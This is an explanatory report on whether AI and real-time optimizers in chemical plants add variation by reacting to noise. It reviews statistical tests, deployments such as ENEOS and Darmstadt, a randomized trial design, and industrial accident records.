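The refit found a solution in only 59.7% of the cycles. Eleven of the fitted parameters described the crude oil, which changed about once a week. Successive estimates were about an hour and a half apart, yet many of the parameters often jumped by 20% from one estimate to the next. The oil could not have changed that much, so most of the movement must have come from the measurements, the model or the fitting method.

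The software limited each parameter to a physically reasonable range, and one of the eleven was at its limit in 92% of the successful refits. These limits prevent absurd estimates, but they push the remaining error into other parameters.

The package also predicted how much each new set of setpoints would raise profit. The predicted gain was always positive, since the optimizer compared its chosen optimum with the current setpoints in the same model, but the median was only 0.01%. Câmara and colleagues then compared the profit calculated at the start of each cycle with the profit predicted in the previous cycle. The median difference was negative, so profit usually fell short of the prediction.

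The optimizer's curse would produce this pattern. The team concluded that the optimizer was adding useless variation to the setpoints and that some changes could have lowered profit. However, the comparison doesn't show whether a typical change left the plant worse off than before, because it uses predicted profit as the baseline. Changes in the feed between cycles could also have affected the comparison, and both figures came from the same imperfect model. Still, a shortfall of more than about 0.01% would have cancelled the median gain.

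### Testing a new optimum before using it

Two decades earlier, Miletic and Marlin had warned in *Results analysis for real-time optimization (RTO)* (1996) that RTO might change a plant's operation too often in response to measurement noise. Their remedy, results analysis, implements a new optimum only if it differs from the last one by more than common-cause variation can explain. *On-line Statistical Results Analysis in Real-Time Operations Optimization* (1998) developed the method with tests based on control charts, and in its case studies, a plant could earn more by making fewer changes.

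The software first estimates the measurement noise and calculates how much scatter it causes in the recommended setpoints, using the covariance formula above. With a single setpoint, the test statistic is

T² = (new setpoint − current setpoint)²/variance of the recommended setpoint

If T² exceeds a limit, the software sends the new setpoint to the plant. With several setpoints, the full covariance matrix replaces the variance, because a combination of small changes can be unusual even when each change is ordinary.

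Cheng and Zafiriou (2002), in *Results Analysis for Iterative Feedback Steady-State Optimization*, applied the test to a simulated reactor with two setpoints. Their optimizer used measurements to correct its search direction and did not refit a model. During the first 22 periods, its moves brought the reactor close to the optimum. After that, it reacted only to noise. Adding the test at the 99% level stopped the later moves. It also blocked one of the earlier moves, but this did not affect the result. The unneeded moves had reduced profit only slightly, but Cheng and Zafiriou noted that moving the plant to new setpoints can have its own costs.

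*Results diagnosis for real-time process operations optimization* (1998), also by Miletic and Marlin, added a test for refits in which two parameters have such similar effects on the measurements that noise pushes one far up and the other far down with almost no change in the fit. The test can keep such estimates out of the optimization. Results analysis can't correct a model that is wrong in the same way every time. Neither it nor the 1998 test would reliably catch a phantom optimum like those that Dake and colleagues found, because the same false optimum can recur in every cycle.

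Yip and Marlin extended results analysis to optima that lie at a limit, where noise can move the calculated optimum in some directions but not in others. Their method draws confidence regions around the last implemented optimum and the new one, then finds the confidence level at which they just touch. The plant moves to the new optimum only if this level is above a threshold, which can be set anywhere from 0 (accept every recommendation) to 1 (reject them all).

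The test of the method used a simulated reactor with two setpoints, feed flow and temperature. The measurements had errors of 1% for flows and 3% for compositions, and the model had the correct structure. The only real change in 100 cycles was a 50% increase in one reaction-rate parameter at cycle 50.

How much noise a given threshold lets through follows from the geometry. For two setpoints away from any limit, with independent estimates of equal uncertainty, the chance that noise alone triggers a move is (1 − threshold)². The table sets this calculation beside the profits that Yip and Marlin reported:

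| Threshold | Chance that noise alone triggers a move | Total profit over 100 cycles |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 100% | $106,570 |
| 0.5 | 25% | $106,670 |
| 0.7 | 9% | $106,370 |

The better threshold raised profit by 0.09%, and the stricter one lowered it by 0.19%. Even the stricter threshold was lenient compared with a control chart, since matching the false-alarm rate of limits at three standard deviations would require a threshold of about 0.95.

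The dryer example helps explain why the gain is so small. When the test rejects a recommendation, the plant stays at an earlier recommendation that was just as noisy. If the estimates are independent and equally uncertain, the test makes the plant move less often but doesn't reduce its average distance from the optimum, and the long-run average loss remains €4 an hour at any threshold below 1.

Missing a real change is much more expensive than reacting to noise. If the dryer's true optimum shifts by 6 degrees, the plant loses an extra €36 an hour, nine times the loss from noise, until the setpoint follows. With a threshold of 0.7, the test would reject the first recommendation after such a shift about a quarter of the time.

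Yip and Marlin's figures come from one simulated scenario with no reported repeat runs, so chance may account for part of a difference as small as 0.09%. A plant would also struggle to choose the threshold from its own profits. If daily profit varies with a standard deviation of 2%, engineers would need about 3,200 days at each of two thresholds for a 0.1% difference to be twice its standard error. Choosing the threshold in a simulation with realistic noise and real changes would be more practical.

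The case for results analysis is strongest when changing setpoints is expensive, for example because the plant makes off-specification material during each transition. If changes are cheap and the optimum shifts often, a strict test could easily cost more than it saves.

### Smaller moves and faster updates

A filter that applies only part of each recommended move can reduce the average loss as well as the movement. Like the partial corrections of a low-level controller, it averages successive recommendations. If the filter applies a fraction k of each move and the recommendations are independent, the variance of the setpoint falls to k/(2 − k) times that of the recommendations. At k = 0.4, the variance falls to one quarter, and the dryer's average loss from noise falls from €4 to €1 an hour. However, the filter also slows the response to real changes. After a 6-degree shift, 3.6 degrees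 remain uncorrected after one cycle and about 2.2 after two.

Matias, Oliveira and colleagues, in *Real-time optimization with persistent parameter adaptation applied to experimental rig*, used a filter with this value in a laboratory model of two subsea oil wells. Water stood in for oil, and injected air helped lift it up the pipes. The optimizer divided a limited supply of air between the wells while the team changed the flow from each one. The conventional version refitted its model only after detecting steady state, whereas the new version updated its parameters every 10 seconds with a Kalman filter, a state estimator like the one in Petersen's MPC.

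The conventional version increased liquid production by 3.9% compared with an equal split of the air, and the new version increased it by 4.9%. The new version's profits were also more consistent over four runs. Both versions applied only 40% of each recommended move, so this filter doesn't explain the difference. Most of the advantage came while conditions were changing, and the two versions performed similarly when conditions were steady. Faster updating is useful when conditions really change, but the experiment doesn't show that it would help a plant where most of the variation in measurements is noise.

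Another approach is to limit how far the optimizer can move at each step. In *Adaptive Tuning of Online Feedback Optimization for Process Control Applications*, Zagorowska, Ortmann and colleagues (2026) proposed a controller that tunes its own step size. Operators specify only how much the inputs and the objective may change between iterations. The controller outperformed standard manual tuning in simulations of a gas-lift system and a chemical reactor. Limiting each move caps the harm from one bad measurement, but a series of small moves can still move the plant far in the wrong direction.

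If an optimizer uses a neural network as its plant model, engineers also have to decide when to retrain the network. In *Real-time optimization with online learning for pressure swing adsorption*, Rebello, Fontana and colleagues (2026) simulated a unit that separates methane from carbon dioxide with a solid adsorbent. Their software retrains the network when the accumulated deviation of methane purity from a reference value is large enough. Like a CUSUM chart, this rule can detect a slow change before the product violates its specification. But accumulated noise will also eventually trigger such a rule unless the rule subtracts an allowance at each step, as the chart in General Electric's resin plant did.

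In one test, the carbon dioxide in the feed rose from 40% to 50%, which the network could not detect from its inputs, and methane purity fell from 92.3% to 76.9%. After retraining on 43 new samples from near the current operating point, the optimizer found settings that raised purity to 90.3%. In another test, the adsorbent gradually lost capacity. Retraining on samples from the whole remaining range of capacity led to settings that violated the limits, while retraining on samples collected at the final capacity led to settings that kept purity above 92.4% once the plant had settled. The outcome depended on which conditions the new samples covered as well as on when the software retrained.

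## What have trials in working plants shown?

An AI optimizer in a working plant usually takes over from operators or a conventional controller, so its benefit depends on how well they controlled the process. Even software that overreacts to noise can reduce variation if the loop it replaces was badly tuned, though it can do worse than a well-tuned one. Plants that have published results mostly report energy savings, which don't show whether the product became more or less variable.

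### How well conventional loops perform

In 1993, David Ender, president of the control consultancy Techmation, published an article about conditions at hundreds of plants. Engineers still quote it, but their accounts of his findings differ. According to Nash (2020), in *Aggregated PID data provides process manufacturers with new insights*, Ender reported that plants ran more than 30% of their controllers manually, and that 65% were either badly tuned or deliberately detuned to hide other faults. Åström and Hägglund (2020), in *PID Control*, give the same figure for manual operation but not the 65%, and say that more than 30% of loops increase short-term variability.

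Van Overschee (2006), in *Robust advanced PID control (RaPID)*, repeated the claim that 65% of loops in automatic mode produce more variance than they would in open loop, with the controller disconnected. Landi cites lower figures, crediting Techmation and others with finding that over 30% of loops increase variability compared with manual control. Landi also quotes Van Overschee's own work with De Moor, which found increased short-term variability in 30% of automatic loops.

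The 65% may have come from adding two groups together. *The Future Internet of Things and Security of its Control Systems* (2016) quotes Starr's figures for a typical plant, where 30% of loops are in manual, 15% have an out-of-range output, 30% increase variability, and only 25% improve the process. The loops with out-of-range outputs and those that increase variability together make up 64% of the loops that aren't in manual. If this guess is right, about 65% of automatic loops fail to help, and a smaller share do harm.

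Even the 30% figure should be read with care, because good control can increase short-term variability. In the drifting process where a fifth of each shock stays permanently (L = 0.2), the change from one reading to the next has a variance of 1.64v without control, where v is the variance of the shocks. Full correction raises this to 4.88v. The best possible gain raises it to 2v, 22% more than with no control, even though the controller is preventing the process from drifting away. To judge a loop, engineers therefore need to compare its total variance over a long period with the controller on and off.

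The larger surveys that followed did not make that comparison either. Desborough and Miller, in *Increasing Customer Value of Industrial Control Performance Monitoring*, reported on 26,000 PID controllers that the automation company Honeywell graded around 2000. The grades combined a minimum-variance benchmark with a measure of oscillation:

| Grade | Share of controllers |
|---|---|
| Excellent | 16% |
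| Acceptable | 16% |
| Fair | 22% |
| Poor | 10% |
| Open loop | 36% |

A controller counted as open loop if, for more than 30% of the record, it was in manual or its output was stuck at a limit. Some of these were working as the plant intended, such as a bypass controller that operators use only at startup. Half of the other controllers were acceptable or better. A controller graded "poor" may still be better than none. General Electric's operators, for example, fell well short of the best achievable control of their resin but still halved its mean squared error.

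Nash's newer data, from 116 plants, look better than Ender's. About 14% of controllers spent most of their time outside their normal mode, and 20% needed tuning. Nash calls Ender's findings anecdotal, because engineers in 1993 lacked the software to analyze large numbers of loops. But Nash is the president of Control Station, which sells such software, and the 116 plants are its customers. Plants that pay to monitor their loops probably maintain them better than average, so the improvement across the industry may be smaller.

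Tuning is only part of the problem. Horch (2005), in *Control loops*, an article for the engineering company ABB, described regular oscillation as the most obvious and serious fault in a loop and listed valve friction among its causes. When a valve sticks, the controller keeps increasing its output until the valve jumps too far, then the same happens in the other direction. Control Engineering's *Regulatory Control is the Foundation for Advanced Process Control* reports that as many as 30% of certain types of valve tended to stick like this in Techmation's tests, and that up to half of all loops needed repairs or configuration changes before anyone could tune them properly. Nash found excessive sticking in only 5% of loops.

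Before installing an AI optimizer, a plant usually checks its sensors, repairs its valves and retunes its basic loops. If it then compares the new results with last year's, the optimizer gets credit for the maintenance and can look better than it is. The fairest comparison is with a conventional controller running on the same repaired equipment.

### The ENEOS distillation column

The longest-running deployment with published details is at ENEOS Materials, a Japanese company that makes butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* describes the project, drawing on a talk by Yoshiro Sakura, a manager in ENEOS Materials' production technology department. Yokogawa, which supplied the software, sponsored the article.

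At the Yokkaichi plant, one distillation column purifies the butadiene. Much of the process was already automatic, but operators still adjusted two valves on this column about every 15 minutes. They did this to keep the liquid level steady and recover as much waste heat as possible, which reduces the need for steam. Sakura's team chose this column because it needed frequent attention, and the team did not want to replace conventional controllers that already worked well.

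The project had four stages:

1. The team built a dynamic simulator from plant data and trained the reinforcement-learning software on it.
2. Engineers reviewed the software's control actions, safety and likely energy savings. If they couldn't explain its behavior or the savings were unclear, they went back to training.
3. For six months, the software ran in advisory mode. Operators reviewed its recommendations and typed the ones they accepted into the plant's control system.
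4. The team closed the loop. Rules limited what the software could do, the existing alarms and safety interlocks stayed active, and operators could switch back to conventional control at any time.

The software ran the column for 35 days, from January 17 to February 21, 2022, without a manual takeover or any off-specification product. At their old pace, operators would have made about 3,400 rounds of adjustments in that time. Over the following year, the software handled seasonal temperature swings of about 40°C and daily changes in the feed, and used about 40% less steam than manual control. It has now run for more than four years, including regular shutdowns, and Sakura reported no problems with the model.

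Chance differences in weather or feed could not easily explain a 40% saving over a year. It's less clear how much of the saving came from the learning. The system was compared with people who acted every 15 minutes, and any automatic controller could have acted more often. In *Smart control, real impact*, Donepudi, Wicmandy and colleagues (2025), employees of Yokogawa and its subsidiary KBC, state that conventional methods could not control this part of the process, but they report no test of a conventional controller on the column.

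Neither article gives the variance of the product before and after the change. Donepudi and colleagues write that the software "minimised" variability in key process variables, but give no figures. The absence of off-specification product is only weak evidence that the variance did not rise. If the specification limits were originally four standard deviations from the average and the optimizer doubled the variance, about 0.47% of the product would fall outside the limits. A laboratory testing one sample per eight-hour shift would still have a 61% chance of finding nothing wrong in 35 days.

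The steam saving doesn't settle the question either, because it is an average, and an optimizer could recover much more heat while still moving the valves more than necessary. A steady liquid level can even be a sign of unnecessary valve movement. Tanks and columns can absorb changes in flow by letting their level rise and fall, but a controller that holds the level too tightly passes those changes on to the next unit. In their survey, Desborough and Miller gave a poor grade to level controllers that sent too much variability downstream. The plant's records of valve positions and downstream flows would show whether this happened at ENEOS.

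The deployment is good evidence against the slow failures that affected early adaptive controllers, because four years of operation would have given a drifting gain plenty of time to cause trouble. But the software may never have been exposed to that risk, because the plant seems to run a frozen policy. Donepudi and colleagues describe their method in general as constantly learning, but they also report that the ENEOS model restarted after a shutdown without retraining, and the stages that Sakura described put all the training before the closed loop. If the policy is frozen, the plant's record is little evidence about software that keeps learning from the process it controls.

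### The Darmstadt heating network

A trial at a research factory at the Technical University of Darmstadt in Germany produced a less favorable result, with more complete figures. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) examines the trial, which took place on the factory's high-temperature heating network. Two gas-fired units generate heat and electricity, a boiler supplies extra heat, and a storage tank lets the factory produce heat when electricity prices make it worthwhile. A second, passive tank acts as a buffer between the heat sources and the users.

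Every three minutes, the policy chose one of three actions for each of the four components it controlled. Each heat source could be turned off or run at one of two temperature setpoints, and the storage tank could charge, discharge or stand idle. The software blocked any choice that would run a generating unit for less than three hours at a time. If the buffer tank became too hot or too cold, the factory's usual rule-based controller took over until the temperature returned to the permitted range.

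The researchers trained the policy on a simulator that they had calibrated with factory data. Over a two-day check, the simulator's totals for electricity and gas differed from the measured ones by 6% and 5%. They then compared the policy with the rule-based controller, both in simulation and in the factory:

| Measure | Simulation, rule-based | Simulation, learned | Factory, rule-based | Factory, learned |
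|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (cents per kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Temperature shortfall (K) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency | 69.7% | 72.1% | 74.7% | 72.4% |
| Mean running time of generating units (hours) | 15.6 | 4.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 |
| CO₂ emissions (grams per kWh) | 266 | 242 | 280 | 276 |

In 90 simulated days, the policy cut costs by 18%. In the factory, where each controller's results covered three days, it cost 4% more than the rule-based controller and let the supply temperature fall much further below target. The cost difference is too small to mean much because the two runs began in different states, and a run that starts with a tank full of hot water needs less fuel. The researchers' measures partly allow for this, but three days is a short time for starting differences to average out. The temperature result is harder to dismiss because the policy's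 shortfall was more than three times the rule-based controller's.

The simulator correctly predicted the rule-based controller's shortfall of 1.1 K, but it greatly overestimated how well the learned policy would perform. Engineers often validate a simulator by checking that it reproduces the plant's past behavior under the old controller. A new policy can take the plant into conditions that this check did not cover. It can also learn to exploit the simulator's errors, as a setpoint optimizer does when it finds a false optimum.

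The policy always kept the storage tank active, switching frequently between charging and discharging, and never used the second generating unit. The frequent switching looks like overreaction, but the trial doesn't show that noise caused it. The policy behaved the same way in the simulator, so errors in the factory's sensors are unlikely to be the main explanation. The researchers also noted that keeping the tank active had a benefit, because the extra water slowed changes in the network's temperature.

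Lademann and colleagues attribute the behavior mainly to three features of the training. The policy received no forecasts of prices or demand, so it could not prepare for favorable periods. The reward may have given too little weight to long-term costs, and the benefits of storing heat arrive late. The discount factor, which sets how much future rewards count compared with immediate ones, was too low.

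The discount factor has a large effect because a day contains 480 three-minute control steps. With a factor of 0.99 per step, a saving that arrives 24 hours later counts for 0.8% of its value. With a factor of 0.999, it counts for 62%. Under the 0.99 factor, storing heat for the next day's prices would add almost nothing to the policy's reward, however accurate its sensors were.

To test whether noise also plays a part, engineers could take recorded readings from the factory, change the temperatures by an amount typical of sensor error, and count how often the frozen policy chooses a different action. If the choice between charging and discharging frequently reverses, some of the switching is a response to noise. Lademann, Clement and colleagues (2026) have released results from the simulations and factory experiments in *Supplementary Material*. These include runs with a model predictive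 controller and a market-based one, so other researchers can at least examine how often each controller switched.

### Other deployments in 2026

In November 2026, the German chemical company Evonik described software called COMPAS that its Oxeno business uses at plants in Marl and Antwerp. One of its uses is separating 1-butene from similar hydrocarbons, which takes a lot of energy. Engineers ran more than a million simulations of the process and trained AI models to reproduce the results in a fraction of a second. The software uses current plant data to recommend efficient operating conditions on a dashboard, and operators decide whether to follow the advice.

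In the first applications, steam use per unit of product fell by about 6% and CO₂ emissions by more than 8.8%. Evonik says such plants often run with a safety margin to protect product quality, which uses extra energy, and that the software helps operators find the best balance between quality and energy use. As with the milk dryer, the size of the margin depends on how much the product varies. Evonik's account gives no figures for that variation and doesn't compare periods with and without the recommendations.

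A plant can still react to noise when an operator, rather than the software, makes the adjustments. Software that updates its recommendations within seconds can change them with every fluctuation in the readings, and a conscientious operator might follow each change. Operators who act only on large or lasting changes would filter out much of the noise. A plant could find out which happens by recording every recommendation and the operator's response.

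Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026) describes Honeywell's live proof of concept with the plastics producer Borouge International at a petrochemical complex in Ruwais, Abu Dhabi. The software is meant to detect abnormal situations and correct them before they develop, using recommendations and automated decisions. The companies see potential for a significant increase in efficiency, but the announcement contains no measured gain and no data on variance.

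This kind of software has to act on early signs of trouble, when a real fault is hardest to tell from chance variation. To judge it, Borouge would therefore need to count both the faults it caught and the times it intervened when nothing was wrong, and measure how those interventions affected the product.

### A randomized on-off trial

No published results from these deployments compare the product's variance with the optimizer on and off under the same conditions, which would show whether the optimizer adds variation. The professor who disconnected the operators' controls at a mineral plant ran a crude version of this test. A plant can run it properly without new equipment if its optimizer already has a simpler, proven fallback controller that takes over when the optimizer is switched off.

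The plant divides the trial into blocks of time, such as one day each, and groups the blocks into pairs. In each pair, a coin toss decides whether the optimizer or the fallback controller runs first. Pairing lets both controllers run in similar weather, with similar feed and equipment. Operators tend to switch an optimizer off when the plant is in trouble, so if they chose the periods instead of tossing a coin, the optimizer would run mostly in calm conditions and look better than it is.

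Some details affect whether the result can be trusted:

- The policy stays frozen during the trial. Otherwise the last blocks would test different software from the first.
- Staff discard the data from the start of each block, until the effects of the previous controller have died away. In a plant with storage, like the one in Darmstadt, they would also need to bring the tanks to a standard level first.
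- The laboratory measures the product with an instrument that the optimizer doesn't use, and the analysts don't know which controller was running. A controller that responds to errors in its own sensor can make that sensor's readings look steady while the product gets worse.
- If operators take over during a block, its results still count toward the controller that the coin toss selected. Leaving out such blocks would remove the optimizer's worst days from its record.

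For each pair, the analyst divides the variance under the optimizer by the variance under the fallback controller and takes the logarithm, so that a doubling and a halving count equally. If the average of these logarithms is negative, the optimizer did better; if it is positive, the fallback controller did. To check whether chance could explain the difference, the analyst recalculates the average for every possible sequence of coin tosses. If fewer than 5% of the sequences give an average at least as far from zero as the actual one, chance is an unlikely explanation.

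The length of the trial depends on the size of the effect. Suppose that each one-day block provides 24 independent measurements of the product, and that the underlying disturbances are equally strong every day. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the plant would need roughly the following:

| Increase in variance | Pairs of blocks | Length of trial |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 45 | 90 days |
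| 50% | 11 | 22 days |
| 100% | 6 | 12 days |

This test needs at least six pairs. Five pairs have only 32 possible sequences, and each has a mirror image with an equally large difference, so even the most extreme result would have a probability of 2 in 32, or about 6%.

Real plants perform better on some days than on others. If these differences double the scatter between pairs, the trial has to be about four times as long, and detecting a 20% increase would take almost a year. Large effects would still show up within a few months. ENEOS's first closed-loop run lasted 35 days, which would have been enough for 17 pairs. Under the assumptions in the table, 17 pairs could detect an increase of about 36%. The same blocks would also have measured the steam saving directly.

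A plant could add a third option, in which nobody adjusts the settings unless a safety limit requires it. This would show whether the process needs constant adjustment and test the old claim that most automatic loops do more harm than good. The blocks with fixed settings have to be long, because drift takes time to build up. In the earlier example with L = 0.2, fixed settings did better than full correction over the first 32 readings, so with hourly readings a one-day block would favor fixed settings even though they would do worse over a month.

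For software in advisory mode, the coin toss can determine whether the dashboard shows its recommendations. The software keeps calculating them while they are hidden, so analysts can also compare them with what operators did on their own.

Trial results should include the variance alongside energy use, valve movement and the share of product outside specification, because an optimizer can improve one and worsen another. If ENEOS found that its software cut steam use by 40% but made the butadiene 20% more variable, it would probably keep the software, as long as the product stayed comfortably within its limits. A plant already operating close to a limit might decide differently.

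Even a well-run trial would probably miss a failure that occurs once every few years, such as an unusual feed arriving while a sensor is faulty. ENEOS's four years of operation are better evidence about such failures than a three-month trial would be, but they cover only one column.

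## What do industrial incident records show about controllers that overreact?

Incident records cover many more plants and years than a trial can, so they are better for finding rare failures. They describe many accidents in which a controller or an operator acted on a misleading signal. The surveys and investigations discussed here attribute no accident to a learned optimizer that reacted to noise. However, the surveys predate such software, and incident records rarely capture extra variation.

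### What the accident surveys count

The French Ministry of Ecology keeps a database of industrial accidents called ARIA. The ministry's *Accident Analysis of Industrial Automation, Part 2/3* (2015) examined 325 accidents through 2012 that involved controllers, their programs and displays, or the people supervising them. In 50 of these, the plant lacked automation that could have prevented or limited the accident. Of the other 275, hardware or software failures directly caused 102, and errors by the people monitoring the process caused 173.

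In about 70% of the monitoring errors, the operator did nothing or reacted too late, which is Shewhart's second mistake, missing a real change. An accident database would probably show this pattern even if unneeded corrections were far more common in practice, because a missed change can cause a spill, while an unneeded correction usually makes the product slightly worse.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) published its own review of control-system failures, *Out of control* (2003). It covers 34 incidents, and FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* gives the share for each primary cause. The last column shows the counts that those percentages imply:

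| Primary cause | Share | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate specification | 44% | 15 |
| Changes after commissioning | 20% | 7 |
| Design and implementation | 15% | 5 |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% | 5 |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% | 2 |

Specification and design together account for about three fifths of the incidents. The French study put the corresponding share at 45%, but it counted several root causes for some accidents, so the figures aren't directly comparable. For a learned controller, the specification would include the noise in its simulator and the terms in its reward.

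The British categories sort incidents by when somebody made the mistake, not by how the controller then behaved. An overreacting controller could therefore appear under specification if nobody stated how noisy the sensor was, or under maintenance if the sensor became noisier with age.

Henry Kister, an engineer at Fluor Daniel, classified failures by what went wrong in the equipment. Kister, in *What Caused Tower Malfunctions in the Last 50 Years?*, surveyed 900 published cases from distillation towers and similar columns. Plugging and coking, in which solids block the tower, led the list with 121 cases. The categories closest to control were:

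| Category | Cases |
|---|---|
| Misleading measurements | 64 |
| Composition control | 33 |
| Control system assembly | 29 |
| Pressure and condenser control | 29 |
| Reboiler and preheater control | 14 |

The last four categories add up to 105, but some cases appear in more than one category, so they account for at most 12% of the 900 cases. Most of the composition problems concerned where to measure temperature, how to use an analyzer, or how to correct temperature readings for pressure. In five of the assembly cases, engineers tried to control the purity of two products at once without allowing for how each loop affected the other. Each correction then disturbed the other loop, a form of overreaction that can happen without noise.

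Kister's survey has no category for controllers that respond to random variation. It also depends on which problems engineers chose to publish. A tower that floods makes a more instructive case history than one that uses a little too much steam because its controller is constantly making adjustments.

### Florida, 2019: a sensor fault that drove an oscillation

One failed electrical connection in Florida caused power to swing across the eastern North American grid. *Eastern Interconnection Oscillation Disturbance* (2019), a report by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), reconstructs the event.

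The plant's steam turbine had a control that compared incoming steam power with electrical output. If the output suddenly drops while steam keeps arriving, a turbine can spin too fast, so the control closes valves to cut off the steam. On January 11, a connection to a voltage-measuring instrument failed, and the calculated electrical output fell far below the actual output, although the turbine was running normally.

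The apparent imbalance exceeded the 20% threshold, so the valves closed. Steam flow and electrical output fell toward zero, and the imbalance disappeared. After a preset time, the valves reopened and the output rose. But the voltage reading was still wrong, so the imbalance returned and the valves closed again. Each cycle took about four seconds, and the turbine's output swung by about 200 megawatts.

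The timing amplified the effect because four seconds is close to the period of one of the grid's natural oscillations, and power swung by about 50 megawatts as far away as New England. The plant had three devices that calculated electrical output, and its control system required two of them to agree. All three used the same voltage signal, so they calculated the same wrong value.

The operators received many alarms but did not see the one that would have identified the control causing the oscillation. Elsewhere, the hotline between grid coordinators was out of order, so they had to call one another individually. One company took generating units off automatic control, but this did not reduce the oscillation.

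After about 18 minutes and more than 250 cycles, the superintendent of plant operations shut the turbine down. The staff still did not know why the valves were moving.

The 20% threshold worked as a dead band, a range of error within which a controller takes no action. It was wide enough to ignore ordinary noise, but it could not prevent a response to a larger sensor fault. Spikes had appeared in the turbine's power readings every few weeks since August 2018 but had seemed too rare to matter. They were early signs of a special cause, meaning a specific problem rather than routine variation, so a filter that discarded them as noise would have hidden a useful warning.

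NERC recommended that turbine controls not depend on a single measurement and that their timers avoid the grid's natural periods. It also suggested that designers consider shutting a turbine down automatically if this kind of alarm persists.

### Merrimack Valley, 2018: a sensor fault with no oscillation

A controller can also keep adjusting in one direction because its actions no longer affect what it measures. This happened in the gas network north of Boston on September 13, 2018, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Overpressurization of Natural Gas Distribution System, Explosions, and Fires in Merrimack Valley* (2019).

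Pressure regulators reduced the gas pressure upstream of the pipes that supplied homes. They measured the pressure in those pipes through small sensing lines. A crew was replacing an old cast-iron main with a plastic one, but the sensing lines were still attached to the old main. The NTSB found that when the crew disconnected the old main, the section with the sensing lines began to lose pressure.

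The regulators responded as they would to a real gas shortage. They opened fully, Lincoln Daily News reported in *Regulator ties pipeline work to deadly Massachusetts gas explosion*, and high-pressure gas entered the neighborhood's low-pressure pipes. Opening the valves could not raise the pressure in the disconnected main, so the error driving them never shrank. Practical Engineering points out that the station's two regulators, the worker and the monitor, both functioned as designed. The NTSB listed the lack of adequate protection against excess pressure as a contributing cause.

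Columbia Gas of Massachusetts ended the event by shutting down the low-pressure system, which cut off 10,894 customers. The fires and explosions killed one person, sent 22 to hospitals and damaged 131 structures. The NTSB blamed weak engineering management for letting the crew abandon the old main before anyone had moved the sensing lines. Better tuning would not have helped, because the sensing lines were accurately measuring the pressure in the abandoned main instead of the one in use.

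Two smaller accidents in the French study also began with sensor faults. In one of them, in 2005, a badly calibrated pressure gauge at a chemical plant caused a control valve to close, and about 0.6 tonnes of hydrogen chloride escaped in ten minutes. The plant had a second gauge, but its control system did not compare the two readings. The plant later added an alarm for when they differ.

In the other case, in 2002, a faulty flow meter caused a valve to open and add nitric acid to a reactor that already had enough, and the reaction overheated. Because of a programming error, bypassing the low-level alarm had also disabled the high-level alarm, and the operator missed three or four other alarms over 20 minutes. The rising temperature triggered a safety shutdown, which drained the reactor into an empty vessel. The accident released a reddish cloud of nitrogen oxides, which hung over the site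 until strong winds dispersed it.

### A coke drum: a real disturbance and a hasty correction

An operator can also respond to a real problem in the right direction but too fast. In one of Kister's refinery cases, a faulty level controller let liquid rise in the bottom of a tower until it covered the vapor inlets. The vapor came from a coke drum, a vessel in which heavy oil breaks down into lighter products and solid coke, so pressure built up in the drum.

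The operator noticed the high level and quickly lowered it. The sudden pressure drop made the drum's contents foam over, which Kister compares to opening a champagne bottle. Kister doesn't say how the foaming ended, but recommends against draining very rapidly.

A controller fault had caused the disturbance, but the disturbance was real by the time the operator acted, so a better noise filter would not have prevented the foaming. An optimizer that tracked only the liquid level could make the same mistake, because the damage occurred in a different vessel.

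### How extra variation can become dangerous

None of these accidents began with common-cause variation. Such variation could still plausibly lead to an accident through a physical mechanism that depends first on how far normal operation is from a safety limit.

Suppose a plant shuts down automatically when a temperature reading is five standard deviations above its average. The plant takes one reading a minute, and the readings follow a normal distribution. If the controller adds variation but the average and the limit stay the same, the expected number of readings above the limit rises steeply:

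| Increase in standard deviation | Readings above the limit per year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.15 |
| 10% | 1.4 |
| 20% | 8 |
| 41% (full correction of white noise) | 107 |

Real processes seldom follow a normal distribution this far from the average, and many shutdown systems wait for more than one high reading, so a plant should not use these figures as a forecast. But they show why a change that barely affects the product can have a large effect on the number of shutdowns. The plant could avoid the extra shutdowns by lowering its average temperature, but it would lose some output or quality.

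A trip usually prevents an accident, but the plant then has to restart. More than half of the 325 accidents in the French study happened outside normal operation, during phases such as maintenance and restarts. Most plants spend most of their time in normal operation, so the risk per hour is probably much higher in the other phases.

The French Ministry of Ecology's *Accident Analysis of Industrial Automation, Part 1/3* (2014) examined 345 accidents involving faulty or missing sensors. In all four industries it covered, shutdowns and restarts were more than three times as common among these accidents as among the industry's accidents overall. In one 2009 case, a chemical plant restarted a refrigeration system after staff had removed a pressure sensor. The pressure control went out of bounds, and a safety valve released 200 kg of ammonia. The plant evacuated 300 employees.

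Unneeded corrections also wear out equipment. A valve adjusted as much as the drifting dryer's heater was under full correction will tend to wear sooner, and a worn valve may stick. Valves and other actuators accounted for 50% of the malfunctions in control and safety systems at the facilities of ten international oil groups between 1981 and 2009, and sensors accounted for another 42%.

Fast movements can also damage pipes. At a French glue factory in 2004, valves that closed too quickly sent pressure shocks through a feed line, and 50 liters of caustic soda leaked, some of which reached a river. The factory repaired the pipes and changed the control program.

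Each adjustment entered by hand is also a chance to make a mistake. In 2007, an operator at a French refinery meant to reduce a valve's opening from 20% to 19.5% but entered a value below 10%. The unit tripped, and the refinery burned off hydrocarbons for about six hours. It then told operators to change the setting only in steps of half a percentage point, or one point at most. An advisory optimizer that keeps recommending small changes in response to noise would create more chances for such mistakes without improving the product.

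Extra variation also pushes more readings past alarm limits, and the resulting false alarms can hide a real fault. Many control rooms already have too many alarms. According to figures in the French study, North American oil plants average 1,200 a day and chemical plants 1,500, compared with a recommended 150 to 300.

In May 2011, newly installed level sensors at a French refinery were giving many false alarms in cold weather. Staff had mistakenly scheduled a full tank for filling, and the control room operator could not distinguish its alarm from the false ones on neighboring tanks. About 1,000 cubic meters of fuel oil overflowed before an employee on rounds noticed the spill. The false alarms came from a sensor fault, but alarms caused by an overactive controller could also hide a real one.

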